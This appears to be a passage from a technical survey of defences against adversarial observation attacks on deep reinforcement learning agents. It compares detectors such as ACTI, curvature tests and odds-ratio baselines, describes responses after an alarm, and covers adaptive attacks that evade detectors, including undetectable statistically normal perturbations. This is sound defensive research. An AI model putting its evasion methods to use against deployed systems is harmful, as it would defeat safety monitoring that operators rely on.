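If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the subtraction should cancel much of the difficulty. ACTI then compares i_t with its average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of clean episodes:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Suppose the two log-likelihoods are −3.0 and −2.4, so their difference, i_t, is −0.6. If i_t averages 0.4 at that step in clean episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then −0.6 is five standard deviations below the average and z_t is 5. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z_t.

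Averaging makes small, lasting changes easier to detect. For Gaussian i_t, z_t has a mean of about 0.8 in clean play. If an anomaly raises that mean to 1.2, the increase is 0.7 times the standard deviation of a single z_t but 3 times that of a 20-step average, provided the steps are independent.

The per-step values μ(t) and σ(t) build time matching into the detector. They suit tasks whose episodes start and unfold similarly. A robot that works continuously has no episode step at which to look up these values, so it would need another reference, such as its position in a walking cycle.

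Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking tasks and a simplified version of Breakout, with ten separately trained policies for each task. Before running any detector, they set the strength of each anomaly based on its effect on the observations or actions. Only four anomalies met their criteria in all six tasks: random noise, readings dropping to zero, a sudden shift in the readings' average and spread, and a stuck actuator.

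These are faults and shifts that no attacker optimised to mislead the policy. Three of the four were edits to finished recordings, so the agent never acted on the altered readings, whereas in a real attack it would. The results therefore show which design choices help against faults, but they don't measure how often the detectors would catch attacks.

With matched times, the main results were:

| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% | Average delay in steps |
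|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 |
| CUSUM on the readings | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest anomalies, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. DEEDEE was not among the detectors tested.

Smoothing helped most. For anomalies of medium strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Comparing each score with clean scores from the same step, rather than from all steps, raised AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the alarm about 16 steps earlier.

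PEDM scores each transition on its own, without this kind of smoothing. ACTI's overall lead over PEDM was 0.041, about as much as smoothing added to ACTI. Much of the lead might therefore disappear if PEDM's scores were averaged in the same way, but Mittag and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Including the agent's actions raised the AUROC by 0.010. In an early trial with one policy and no matched times, the gain had appeared to be 0.09. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies mostly chose the same action in a given state, so the action added little information beyond the state. The gain might be larger for policies that act more randomly.

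The reverse model, which gave ACTI its name, did not help. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC 0.002 higher, which could be chance. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner and did significantly better on a measure that combines precision and recall. The reverse model may not have helped because the per-step comparison already corrects for hard-to-predict moments. Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version.

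In the same check on clean episodes, eight of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, gave significantly different scores to early and late steps even though nothing had changed. DEXTER did not, so drift is less likely to explain its earlier results.

The delays in the table look short partly because the thresholds were low enough that most detectors raised alarms on about 5% of clean steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after 20 steps on average, so a delay of 11 steps is only modest evidence of quick detection. Smoothing groups false alarms into fewer, longer ones.

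The methods differ more clearly in computing time. An agent making 15 decisions a second has 67 milliseconds between them. ACTI took about 1.7 microseconds to score a transition and PEDM about 222 microseconds, both negligible by comparison. DEXTER's time depended on the task, ranging from 4 milliseconds to 117 milliseconds on Breakout, where it would have been too slow to keep up.

Among the anomalies tested in only some of the tasks, observation delay remained difficult to detect, with ACTI's AUROC at about 0.68 on both LunarLander and Breakout. Each delayed observation is a real one from up to ten steps earlier, and the delayed observations follow each other just as the originals did. After the delay begins, the main inconsistency is that the observations don't match the actions recorded beside them, and an action often has only a small effect on the next observation.

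## Testing how the policy behaves around a single observation

A detector that uses earlier observations is weakest when the attacker has altered those too, and one that accumulates evidence cannot react to the first altered frame. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a test that avoids both problems because it needs only the current observation and the policy network. The detector makes a small change of its own to the observation and measures how strongly the policy still prefers the action it was about to take. Feature squeezing and dropout, two of Lin and colleagues' baselines, also disturb the input or the network, but this test specifically measures curvature, the rate at which a slope changes.

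### The cost of an observation

The test starts from a cost, the cross-entropy between the policy and a target distribution τ over actions:

J(s, τ) = −Σ_a τ(a) log π(a|s)

Here s is the observation the agent received, whether or not it was altered. The detector sets the target distribution τ to put all its probability on a*, the action the policy ranks highest at s. The loss is then −log π(a*|s), which is 0.105 when the policy gives a* a probability of 0.90 and 0.511 when it gives 0.60. The target stays fixed while the detector changes the observation, so a rising loss means the policy is giving a* a lower probability.

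The simpler of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's two tests, called first-order, adds random Gaussian noise η to the observation and records the change in cost:

K(s, η) = J(s + η, τ) − J(s, τ)

The operator computes the mean and standard deviation of K during a clean run. In use, the detector raises an alarm when K is more than t standard deviations from that mean.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the average of K was reasonably well separated between clean and attacked observations, so the cost must curve near s. If it were linear there, noise would raise it as often as it lowered it, so K would average zero for both kinds of observation and only its spread could differ. To second order, the average of K is half the variance of the noise times the sum of the curvatures along every pixel. In Pong that sum has 28,224 terms, most of which may be unrelated to the attack.

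### A step along the gradient

The second-order test measures curvature in one chosen direction. The natural choice would be the direction in which the cost curves downward most. Finding it exactly requires the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which for a Pong observation has about 797 million entries. An agent can't compute that at every step, so the detector uses the sign of the gradient instead:

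1. Run the policy on s, find a*, and compute the cost J(s, τ) and its gradient ∇J with respect to the pixels.
2. Choose a step η = h · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖, where h is a small constant and ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient.
3. Use the gradient to predict the cost after the step: J(s, τ) + ∇J · η.
4. Run the policy on s + η, and let L be the actual cost minus the predicted one.
5. Raise an alarm if L is more than t standard deviations from its average in a clean run.

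If the scores are Gaussian, a false positive rate of 1% would require a t of about 2.6. For each observation, the detector computes one gradient and runs the policy twice. This is about as much work as computing an FGSM perturbation, so the test should fit easily between decisions. The detector doesn't require training a second network or having examples of attacks.

For a short step η, L is approximately ½ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian, or half the curvature in the step's direction times the step's squared length. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's expansion leaves out the ½. This doesn't affect detection, because the detector measures L directly, and calibration would correct for any constant factor.

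Suppose the step has length 0.05 and the cost rises with a slope of 1.6 in that direction. The curvature is −40 at a clean observation and −4 at an attacked one:

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the step | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Predicted cost after it | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Actual cost after it | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| L | −0.050 | −0.005 |

If clean scores average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attacked observation lies 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The policy's confidence and the slope are the same for the clean and attacked observations, so only the curvature distinguishes them.

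In practice the length of the step varies, because step 2 divides by the length of the gradient. At the same curvature, halving the gradient's length doubles the step and quadruples L. The score therefore depends on slope as well as curvature, and some of the detector's success may come from differences in slope.

### Why an attacked observation should curve less

Training adjusts the network's weights to work across all the states the agent visits. It does not tune the pixels of any one frame, so nothing in it stops the cost from curving sharply as those pixels change. An attacker does tune the pixels of one frame. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model the attacker as minimising

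f(s) = J(s, τ) + D(s)

where τ is now the action the attacker wants and D measures the distance from the original observation. If the attack succeeds, that action becomes the policy's top choice, so the detector examines the same cost that the attacker minimised.

Their proposition assumes that the attacker reaches a local minimum s* of f, and that D curves upward by at most c in any direction. It follows that J curves downward by at most c at s*. To see why, take any direction v of length 1. At a local minimum f cannot curve downward along v, and its curvature is the sum of the curvatures of J and D:

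0 ≤ vᵀ∇²f(s*)v = vᵀ∇²J(s*, τ)v + vᵀ∇²D(s*)v ≤ vᵀ∇²J(s*, τ)v + c

Rearranging gives vᵀ∇²J(s*, τ)v ≥ −c, which completes the proof.

For example, if D is twice the squared distance, its curvature is 4 in every direction. At a point where J has a curvature of −40, f has a curvature of −36, so the attacker would keep moving to lower f. At a local minimum of f, the curvature of J is at least −4.

The slopes also explain why the gradient is a sensible direction to test. At s*, the slopes of J and D cancel. D rises as the observation moves away from the clean frame, so J must rise as the observation moves back. A step up the gradient of J therefore moves the observation roughly back towards the clean frame.

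### Where the assumption fails

Real attacks often stop at points that are not local minima of f. FGSM does not search for a minimum, and PGD may stop at its distance limit while the loss is still falling. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge this and argue that a distance limit acts much like the distance term in f. The proposition also gives no lower bound on the curvature at clean observations. That part of the argument rests on their measurements, in which clean scores were mostly negative and close together, and attacked scores were clearly higher.

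A more basic difficulty is that, for the usual Atari networks, the proposition motivates the test more than it explains the results. These networks consist largely of rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. The network's outputs are therefore linear in the pixels, except at creases where some unit switches on or off. If a softmax turns these outputs into probabilities, J can curve upward between creases but never downward. The bound in the proposition then holds at almost every observation, clean or attacked, so it cannot separate them. L can be negative only if the step crosses a crease, so a very short step would miss the effect.

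The argument is even weaker for perturbations that were not optimised for the current frame. Under a universal perturbation, for example, the frame need not be near a minimum of any objective. The test has even less to detect when an opponent perturbs nothing and wins by making strange but legal moves.

The test does not carry over directly to control tasks either. Suppose a policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed spread, and the detector takes the mean as the target action. The loss then depends on the squared distance between μ(s + η) and μ(s), which is smallest when η is zero. The gradient is therefore zero at that point and gives no direction for a step.

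### The odds-ratio baseline

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen compared their tests with an earlier detector for image classifiers, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). Roth et al. argue that an attacker's perturbation is fitted so closely to one input that random noise partly undoes it, so adding noise should move the network's outputs back towards the correct class.

Their detector works on logits, the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. For each alternative class, it subtracts the predicted class's logit from the alternative's, which gives the log-odds between the two. It then adds noise to the input many times and measures the average change in the log-odds. Because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, it standardizes each shift using the mean and standard deviation for that pair on clean inputs.

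Suppose an attacked Pong agent is about to choose "stay", and the log-odds of "up" against "stay" are −0.5. When noise is added to the frame, they average −0.1, a shift of 0.4 towards "up". If the shift for this pair averages 0.05 on clean frames, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacked frame's score is (0.4 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 3.5. The detector raises an alarm when the score for any alternative action exceeds that action's threshold. The action whose score exceeds its threshold by the most is also a guess at what the network would have chosen without the attack.

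Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a false positive rate below 1%. It also guessed the correct class of most attacked images, for an accuracy of 92%. They concluded that an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

### Detection rates on seven Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested all three detectors on agents trained with a variant of DQN, in RiverRaid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They used FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's method and four other attacks. Two of these are versions of PGD that carry some momentum from one step to the next. The other two are DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the observation towards the nearest boundary between two actions, and the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's method that tends to change few pixels.

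The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates over the seven games, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Attack | Second-order | First-order | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
| PGD with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| PGD with Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
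| Carlini and Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

The second-order test had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. In the other two, both with Nesterov momentum, the first-order test was slightly ahead. The choice of direction mattered most in Robotank, where the first-order test detected 41% of FGSM attacks and the second-order test detected 99.9%.

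The results across attacks don't fit the theory well. The second-order test does worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack and the elastic-net attack, which explicitly minimise a cost plus a distance, as the proposition assumes, and best against FGSM, which does not. The size of the perturbation may matter more, because an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change leaves the observation close to the original, so the observation's score may also stay close to the original score.

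The detector could reduce false alarms by sounding the alarm only when the scores of three of the last five frames exceed the threshold. If the frames were independent, the false positive rate would fall from 1 in 100 frames to about 1 in 100,000. Even at 71.3% per frame, the lowest detection rate against Carlini and Wagner's attack, this rule would catch about 85% of continuous attacks within five frames, or a third of a second at 15 decisions a second. Successive frames are similar, so false alarms would cluster and the real gain would be smaller. The rule would also miss an attack on only one or two frames.

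Visual foresight came six years before the work of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, who describe theirs as the first on detection in deep reinforcement learning. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists both methods. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not include visual foresight in their experiments, so how the two methods compare on the same agents and attacks is unknown.

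### Attackers who know the test

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the odds-ratio test on image classifiers and found that a suitable attack cut its detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a version that combined ten kinds of noise. The attack uses feature matching, which makes the network's outputs on the altered input resemble those on an ordinary input of another class. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the re-examination traced the failure to the common misconception that a test built for certain attacks will work for all attacks.

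Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried feature matching on six of their games. The odds-ratio test caught between 0.6% and 1.6% of the altered observations. Its false positive rate was 1%, so it did about as well as random guessing. The second-order test still caught between 86% and 99%.

Feature matching was not designed against the curvature test, though, so they also built an attack that was. It extends Carlini and Wagner's method by including the detector's score in what the attacker minimises, and they searched widely for the settings that worked best. They built a matching attack for the first-order test, averaging over its random noise. These are the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

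| Game | Second-order, attacker unaware | Second-order, attacker aware | First-order, attacker unaware | First-order, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 0.910 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 |
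| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

The average share of attacks that the second-order test missed rose from 14% to 37%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen take the remaining detections as a sign of a fundamental trade-off between misleading the policy and keeping the score low. The proposition they cite in support applies to an attacker who minimises only cost plus distance. An attacker who also minimises the score is minimising a different quantity, so the bound need not hold.

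Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also limited their search to settings that reduced the attack's impact on the agent's performance by at most 10%. An attacker willing to do half as much damage might be much harder to detect, as Chen and colleagues found with their robot model.

The per-frame rates can also overstate how well the detector works. An attacker who can compute the score knows in advance whether altering a frame would trigger an alarm, and can leave that frame unaltered if so. A test that catches 63% of altered frames in an experiment may catch a far smaller share when the attacker chooses which frames to alter.

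Research on image classifiers has continued to test detectors in this way. *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacked each detector using that detector's score, with thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images. Detectors that relied on the classifier's confidence or internal features let through substantially more attacks than the paper's own method. *USAD* (2026) changed only the part of the attack aimed at the detector, which makes results for different detectors easier to compare. It found its detector substantially more robust than a recent one that, like the tests above, judges a single input by perturbing it.

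### Newer detectors on Atari frames

Wu and colleagues describe several other detectors built for reinforcement learning. Xiang and colleagues' detector protects robots that plan paths with Q-learning. It uses principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. Yang and colleagues' detector separates the high-frequency patterns typical of perturbations from the content of the scene. It is trained partly on adversarial examples, so unlike the curvature test, it may depend on which attacks the training included.

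*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* used two general-purpose detectors, EPS-AD and Layer Regression, in its February 2026 tests. EPS-AD adds noise of several strengths to an input and uses a generative model to check whether the results behave like those from natural data. It did well against gradient attacks on photographs in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), where the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

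*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) introduces Layer Regression, a detector trained on clean data to predict a network's late-layer features from its early-layer features. It treats a large prediction error as a sign of attack, because a small perturbation changes the early features only slightly but has to change the late ones a lot to alter the output.

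On Atari frames both detectors caught most FGSM perturbations but fewer than half of those from the paper's new attack:

| Game | FGSM, EPS-AD | FGSM, Layer Regression | New attack, EPS-AD | New attack, Layer Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qbert | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

In Pong an older attack that generates its perturbations with a neural network was slightly harder still to detect, at 0.43 and 0.34.

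The paper reports these detection rates without a false positive rate, which makes them hard to interpret. A detector that flagged 45% of all frames at random would match EPS-AD's result on the new attack in Pong. The difference in detection rates between attacks is more informative, because a detector with a fixed threshold has the same false positive rate for all of them. The new attack had low detection rates without being trained against either detector.

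The paper does not include the curvature test, and the evidence for that test still appears to come only from Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's experiments. The new attack would be a hard case for the test. A transformer, a network designed for sequences, learns from recorded attacks and then produces each perturbation in a single pass, using past observations, actions and perturbations. It does not search around the current frame, so there is no particular reason to expect the altered observation to lie near a local minimum, where the proposition would limit its curvature.

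## What the agent can do after an alarm

A detector improves an agent's return only if the agent then acts better than it would have on the altered observation. The agent can act on a predicted frame, clean the observation, switch to a more cautious policy, or stop. Each response has a drawback when the alarm is false. Some agents clean every observation without using an alarm.

### Acting on the predicted frame

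Visual foresight compares the policy's actions on the received and predicted frames, so the agent already has a substitute action when an alarm is raised. In Lin and colleagues' method, the agent then samples its action from π(·|ô_t), the policy's distribution for the predicted frame, instead of the one for the received frame. If "stay" is the most likely action for the attacked frame and "up" is the most likely for the predicted frame, the agent will usually go up.

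Experiments on five Atari games varied the share of attacked steps from none to all, with rewards averaged over five runs per game. Agents that used predicted frames to choose their actions after an alarm still performed well when the attacker altered a large share of the steps, but agents that took a random action after each alarm did not. The same detector raised the alarms in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the substitute action.

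Tekgul and colleagues wrote their own version of visual foresight and tested it with larger perturbations. Besides FGSM, they used four attacks that add a fixed pattern:

- UAP-S is a universal perturbation with a separate pattern for each of the four stacked frames.
- UAP-O is a universal perturbation that uses one pattern for all four.
- OSFW averages FGSM's gradients over a run of frames and adds the resulting pattern to the rest of that game.
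- OSFW(U) computes such a pattern once and reuses it in later games.

The table shows average returns over ten games of Pong for a DQN agent, where 21 is a perfect score and −21 the worst. Zhang and colleagues trained the robust agent with their penalty on changes in behaviour.

| Attack | No defence, ε = 0.01 | Frame prediction, ε = 0.01 | Robust agent, ε = 0.01 | Frame prediction, ε = 0.02 | Robust agent, ε = 0.02 |
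|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 21.0 | 9.4 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 21.0 | 5.3 | −20.6 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | 21.0 | −19.7 | −20.5 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

The FGSM row supports Lin and colleagues' result, at perturbations up to seven times their budget of 0.003. But in the other rows, where the attacks (OSFW and OSFW(U)) use fixed patterns, frame prediction was hardly better than no defence.

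Against UAP-S and UAP-O, frame prediction did better at the larger budget than at 0.01. This suggests that the detector missed many altered frames at 0.01, and that a stronger pattern triggered more alarms and so more substitute actions. If the substitute actions had been the main problem, a stronger pattern should have made the results worse. At a budget of 0.05, however, the return under UAP-O fell sharply, to −14.1.

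The robust agent fully withstood perturbations of 0.01 but lost at 0.02 under every attack. Its training covered perturbations of up to 1/255, or about 0.004, and Tekgul and colleagues report that training with larger ones led to poor performance.

In Freeway, where a chicken earns a point for each road it crosses, the robust agent did much better. It earned 30 points without an attack and at least 29.4 at a budget of 0.02. With frame prediction, the agent earned between 20.9 and 32.6 at 0.01, but at 0.02 its return fell to 1.1 under OSFW and 4.4 under OSFW(U). At 0.05 the robust agent's return dropped to about 21. Sun and Zheng observed a similar score in another robustly trained agent, which moved forward whatever it saw. An agent that scores about 21 in Freeway may therefore have stopped responding to traffic.

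### Stopping

Tekgul and colleagues also compared how often each agent lost at Pong. The agent using AD3, their detector of unusual action patterns, lost no games under any of the five attacks at perturbation sizes of 0.01 and 0.02. The robust agent lost nine of its ten games under FGSM at 0.02 and all ten under each of the other attacks.

AD3 does not improve the agent's play. It monitors an undefended agent, which lost every attacked game when left to finish. The losing rate of zero is partly a result of the scoring rule, which does not count a game as lost if AD3 raises an alarm before the game ends. Under that rule, stopping every game after the first point would also give a losing rate of zero. Because this agent loses every attacked game it finishes, its losing rate is the share of attacked games in which no alarm came in time, and AD3 had detected every attack in Pong.

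The rule also favours AD3 over visual foresight, because games with visual foresight continued to the end even after an alarm. With visual foresight, the agent lost all ten games under OSFW at 0.01, but some might have counted as not lost if the first alarm had ended them.

AD3 did not stop clean games of Pong. In most of the Breakout tests, about three in ten of the DQN agent's games that AD3 stopped were clean.

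Stopping makes most sense when continuing can leave the agent worse off than not playing, as in Pong. In Freeway the score never falls below zero, so stopping only gives up the points still to be won. Tekgul and colleagues suggest that the agent try to recover its performance and suspend the task if it is heading for a loss anyway.

A physical system also needs a safe way to stop, and the alarm must come early enough for the system to use it. A car can brake at a crossing, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Automatic stopping gives the attacker an easier goal, since even a crude perturbation will halt the agent if it triggers the alarm.

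### Switching to a cautious policy

An agent could use a robust policy only after an alarm, since such a policy can earn a lower return when there is no attack. In Tekgul and colleagues' Freeway tests without an attack, the ordinary agent earned 34 points and the robust one 30. If an agent switched to the robust policy only for the 1% of clean steps that raised a false alarm, it would lose about 0.04 points instead of 4, assuming the loss is proportional to the number of steps on which it uses that policy. In Pong, both agents scored the maximum of 21 points, so using the robust policy all the time would lose nothing.

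This estimate is only arithmetic, because Tekgul and colleagues tested the two agents separately, without switching between them. Switching would also be limited by how well the robust policy plays. In Pong at a budget of 0.02, the agent would be switching to a policy that loses, even if the alarm were perfect.

The agent can also be cautious by following Sun and Zheng's rule, which chooses the action with the best worst-case value. When they tested the rule alone in Pong, with perturbations of up to 15/255 (about 0.06), an agent that applied it to random samples around the altered frame scored −21. This is probably because random noise leaves the attacker's pattern in place, so every sample misleads the network in much the same way.

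In a second test, the agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb on a 10 × 10 map, while the attacker could shift its reported position by 0.5 in each coordinate, about the length of one move. With the worst-case rule alone, the agent scored −71, close to the −100 for running out of time. When it instead estimated its true position from the history, it scored 46. Using both, it scored 176, so the worst-case rule helped once the agent had narrowed down where it might be.

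### Cleaning the observation

The agent can clean the observation, which means trying to recover the true one, and keep using its ordinary policy. Xiong and colleagues' denoiser cleans observations only after an alarm. Many other methods clean every observation, which removes the risk of a missed alarm but also changes unperturbed observations.

Simple ways of cleaning the observation can help against simple attacks. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected a simulated car whose observation consists of 25 numbers in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*. One cleaner adds random noise to the observation, a second passes it through an autoencoder, and a third keeps only its components along the main directions of variation. The policy receives the average of the three results.

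| Highway driving | Average reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 |
| FGSM, best result from a single cleaner | 7.15 | 0.24 |
| FGSM, average of three cleaners | 18.38 | 0.09 |

Averaging recovered about half of the lost reward on the highway and almost all of it in a simpler merging task. This may be because the cleaners distort the observation in different ways, so their errors partly cancel. The attacker computed each perturbation using the policy but not the cleaners. The experiment also did not test the cleaners on unaltered observations, so it is unknown how much they lower the reward when there is no attack.

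Diffusion models are more powerful cleaners. To train one, the designer adds random noise of various strengths to clean data, and a network learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise in small steps turns a noisy input into one that resembles the training data. On an attacked frame, the same steps can remove the attacker's pattern along with the noise, because real game frames do not contain that pattern.

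Sun and Zheng use this in an agent called DP-DQN:

1. Record 30 clean episodes and train the diffusion model on their frames.
2. At each step, produce four cleaned versions of the received frame.
3. Choose the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over the four.

During training, the agent also learns from cleaned versions of true frames, so it gets used to the small distortions that cleaning leaves behind. Lin and colleagues had suggested something similar for frame prediction.

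The full version of DP-DQN takes many denoising steps, and the fast version uses a second model that learned to do the same in fewer. The table gives the lowest average return under three attacks with a budget of 15/255, and the speed in Pong:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly trained DQN | −21.0 | 0.0 | 502 |
| DP-DQN, full | 19.3 | 28.6 | 6.6 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 18.2 | 28.9 | 93 |

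Most of the benefit in Pong came from cleaning the frames. Under the strongest kind of attack, which uses reinforcement learning to choose its perturbations, an ordinary DQN with a single cleaned frame scored 18.8, compared with 19.3 for the full method. But the full version needs about 150 milliseconds per frame on the graphics card used in the tests, more than twice the 67 milliseconds between decisions, while the fast version needs about 11 milliseconds.

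Sun and Zheng describe the method as independent of the perturbation budget, and the same trained policy handled every budget they tried, but the cleaning settings changed. The full version took 10 denoising steps against small perturbations and 30 against large ones, and the fast version's settings in Pong varied with both the attack and the budget. An operator who does not know the attack could not choose settings this way. Sun and Zheng found that extra steps took more time but did not reduce return, so a cautious operator could at least set the number of steps high.

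### Cleaning sensor readings

Perturbations are harder to remove from a single list of joint positions and velocities than from an image, because a slightly altered reading often looks like another valid one. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) therefore also gives its diffusion model the agent's last action and earlier observations. The model cleans each new observation 50 times in parallel, and the policy receives the average.

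The model uses its own cleaned versions of earlier observations as history, which keeps the attacker's perturbation out of that history. Visual foresight, in contrast, predicts from frames as the agent received them. But an error in one cleaned observation affects the next. Yang and Xu found that these errors built up badly under ordinary training, so they trained the model on several steps in a row, using its own outputs as history.

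The tests of DMBP used five agents trained from recorded data, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On Hopper, when the recordings came from a partly trained policy, the agents scored between 79 and 103 without an attack. An attack that aimed to change the agent's action as much as possible reduced the scores to between 5 and 52. With DMBP, the scores under this attack were between 38 and 98.

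These attacks were weak. The attacker drew 20 random perturbations and used the most harmful, taking DMBP's output into account. If the policy is close to linear, the worst perturbation pushes each of Hopper's 11 readings to one of its two limits. There are 2,048 such combinations, so 20 random draws are unlikely to come near the worst one.

Cleaning the observations sometimes lowered the agent's score. In Hopper, an agent already trained to resist perturbations scored 80 under a mild attack without DMBP and 59 with it, although its scores varied widely between runs. Yang and Xu do not report scores for DMBP on clean observations.

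DMBP also assumes that the agent knows its true starting state. An attacker who adds a constant offset from the first step breaks that assumption. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) found that DMBP underperformed when observations had an unknown offset, and combined it with a forecasting model that estimates the offset and subtracts it before DMBP runs. The number of denoising steps had to be set by hand for each type and size of noise.

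If an alarm identifies which sensor is at fault, the agent can discard that reading and use the model to fill it in. When Yang and Xu hid one to five readings after the first step, agents trained on recordings from partly trained policies lost little performance. This method works only while the attacker leaves the remaining readings unaltered, and it takes 100 denoising steps instead of 10.

Diffusion cleaning relies on altered observations looking wrong, and Sun and colleagues found that it can fail when they don't. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored at least 28.5 points against pixel perturbations of up to 15/255, but as few as 7.4 when the attacker changed the content of the scene. In Pong, neither DP-DQN nor a version of DMBP for images scored above −14 when the attacker altered every frame in this way.

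### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fraction p of alarms are real, responding to a real one saves G points of return, and responding to a false one costs C. Responding pays off on average if

p · G > (1 − p) · C

In the earlier example with one attacked decision in a thousand, about 8% of alarms were real. At that rate, a response is worthwhile only if using it on a false alarm does less than about 9% of the harm that using it on a real one prevents. A small correction to one action can meet that condition far more easily than ending the task can.

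Returns without an attack show what each defence costs when there is nothing to defend against. Tekgul and colleagues measured the first three rows below, and Sun and Zheng the last two. Their ordinary DQN agents had the same scores, which makes the rows roughly comparable:

| Defence, with no attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| Predicted frame after an alarm | 21.0 | 32.0 |
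| Robust policy at every step | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| DP-DQN, full | 19.9 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 20.8 | 31.2 |

Acting on predicted frames reduced the return by 6% in Freeway and not at all in Pong. These figures are averages, and a single false alarm may do much more damage. False alarms tend to occur when the game is hard to predict, which is also when the predicted frame is least accurate and the agent most needs the real one.

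The observation that replaces a flagged one matters as much as the number of false alarms. The simple detector in the RoAd-RL benchmark repeats the last unflagged observation, and in a simulated highway task it did more harm than the attacks. The repeated observation leaves out everything that has happened since, including the effect of the agent's own action, whereas a predicted frame is meant to include that effect.

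DP-DQN runs at every step, which lowers the agent's score even when there is no attack. Running it only after an alarm would avoid most of that loss, but would leave the agent unprotected whenever the detector missed an attack. This trade-off is more attractive in Freeway, where running DP-DQN at every step lowers the score by 5 points, than in Pong, where it lowers the score by about 1.

Stopping requires by far the lowest false positive rate. At the 1% rate in the earlier example, false alarms would stop the agent within seconds. Limiting needless stops to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.002%.

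## Attacks that keep the observations statistically normal

An attacker can try to make an attack undetectable by showing the agent false observations that are as likely as true ones. If they are exactly as likely, a detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions can do no better than chance, however much data or computing power it has.

### A ceiling on detection rates

As before, P_0 and P_ν are the distributions of histories without and with the attacker. Let α be a test's false positive rate and β its true positive rate. A test reduces every history to one of two outcomes, alarm or no alarm. Merging outcomes can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so every test satisfies

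d(α, β) ≤ KL(P_0 ‖ P_ν), where d(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

The left side is 0 when β equals α and grows as β rises above α. If the divergence between the histories is 0, β must equal α, so the alarm sounds equally often with and without an attack.

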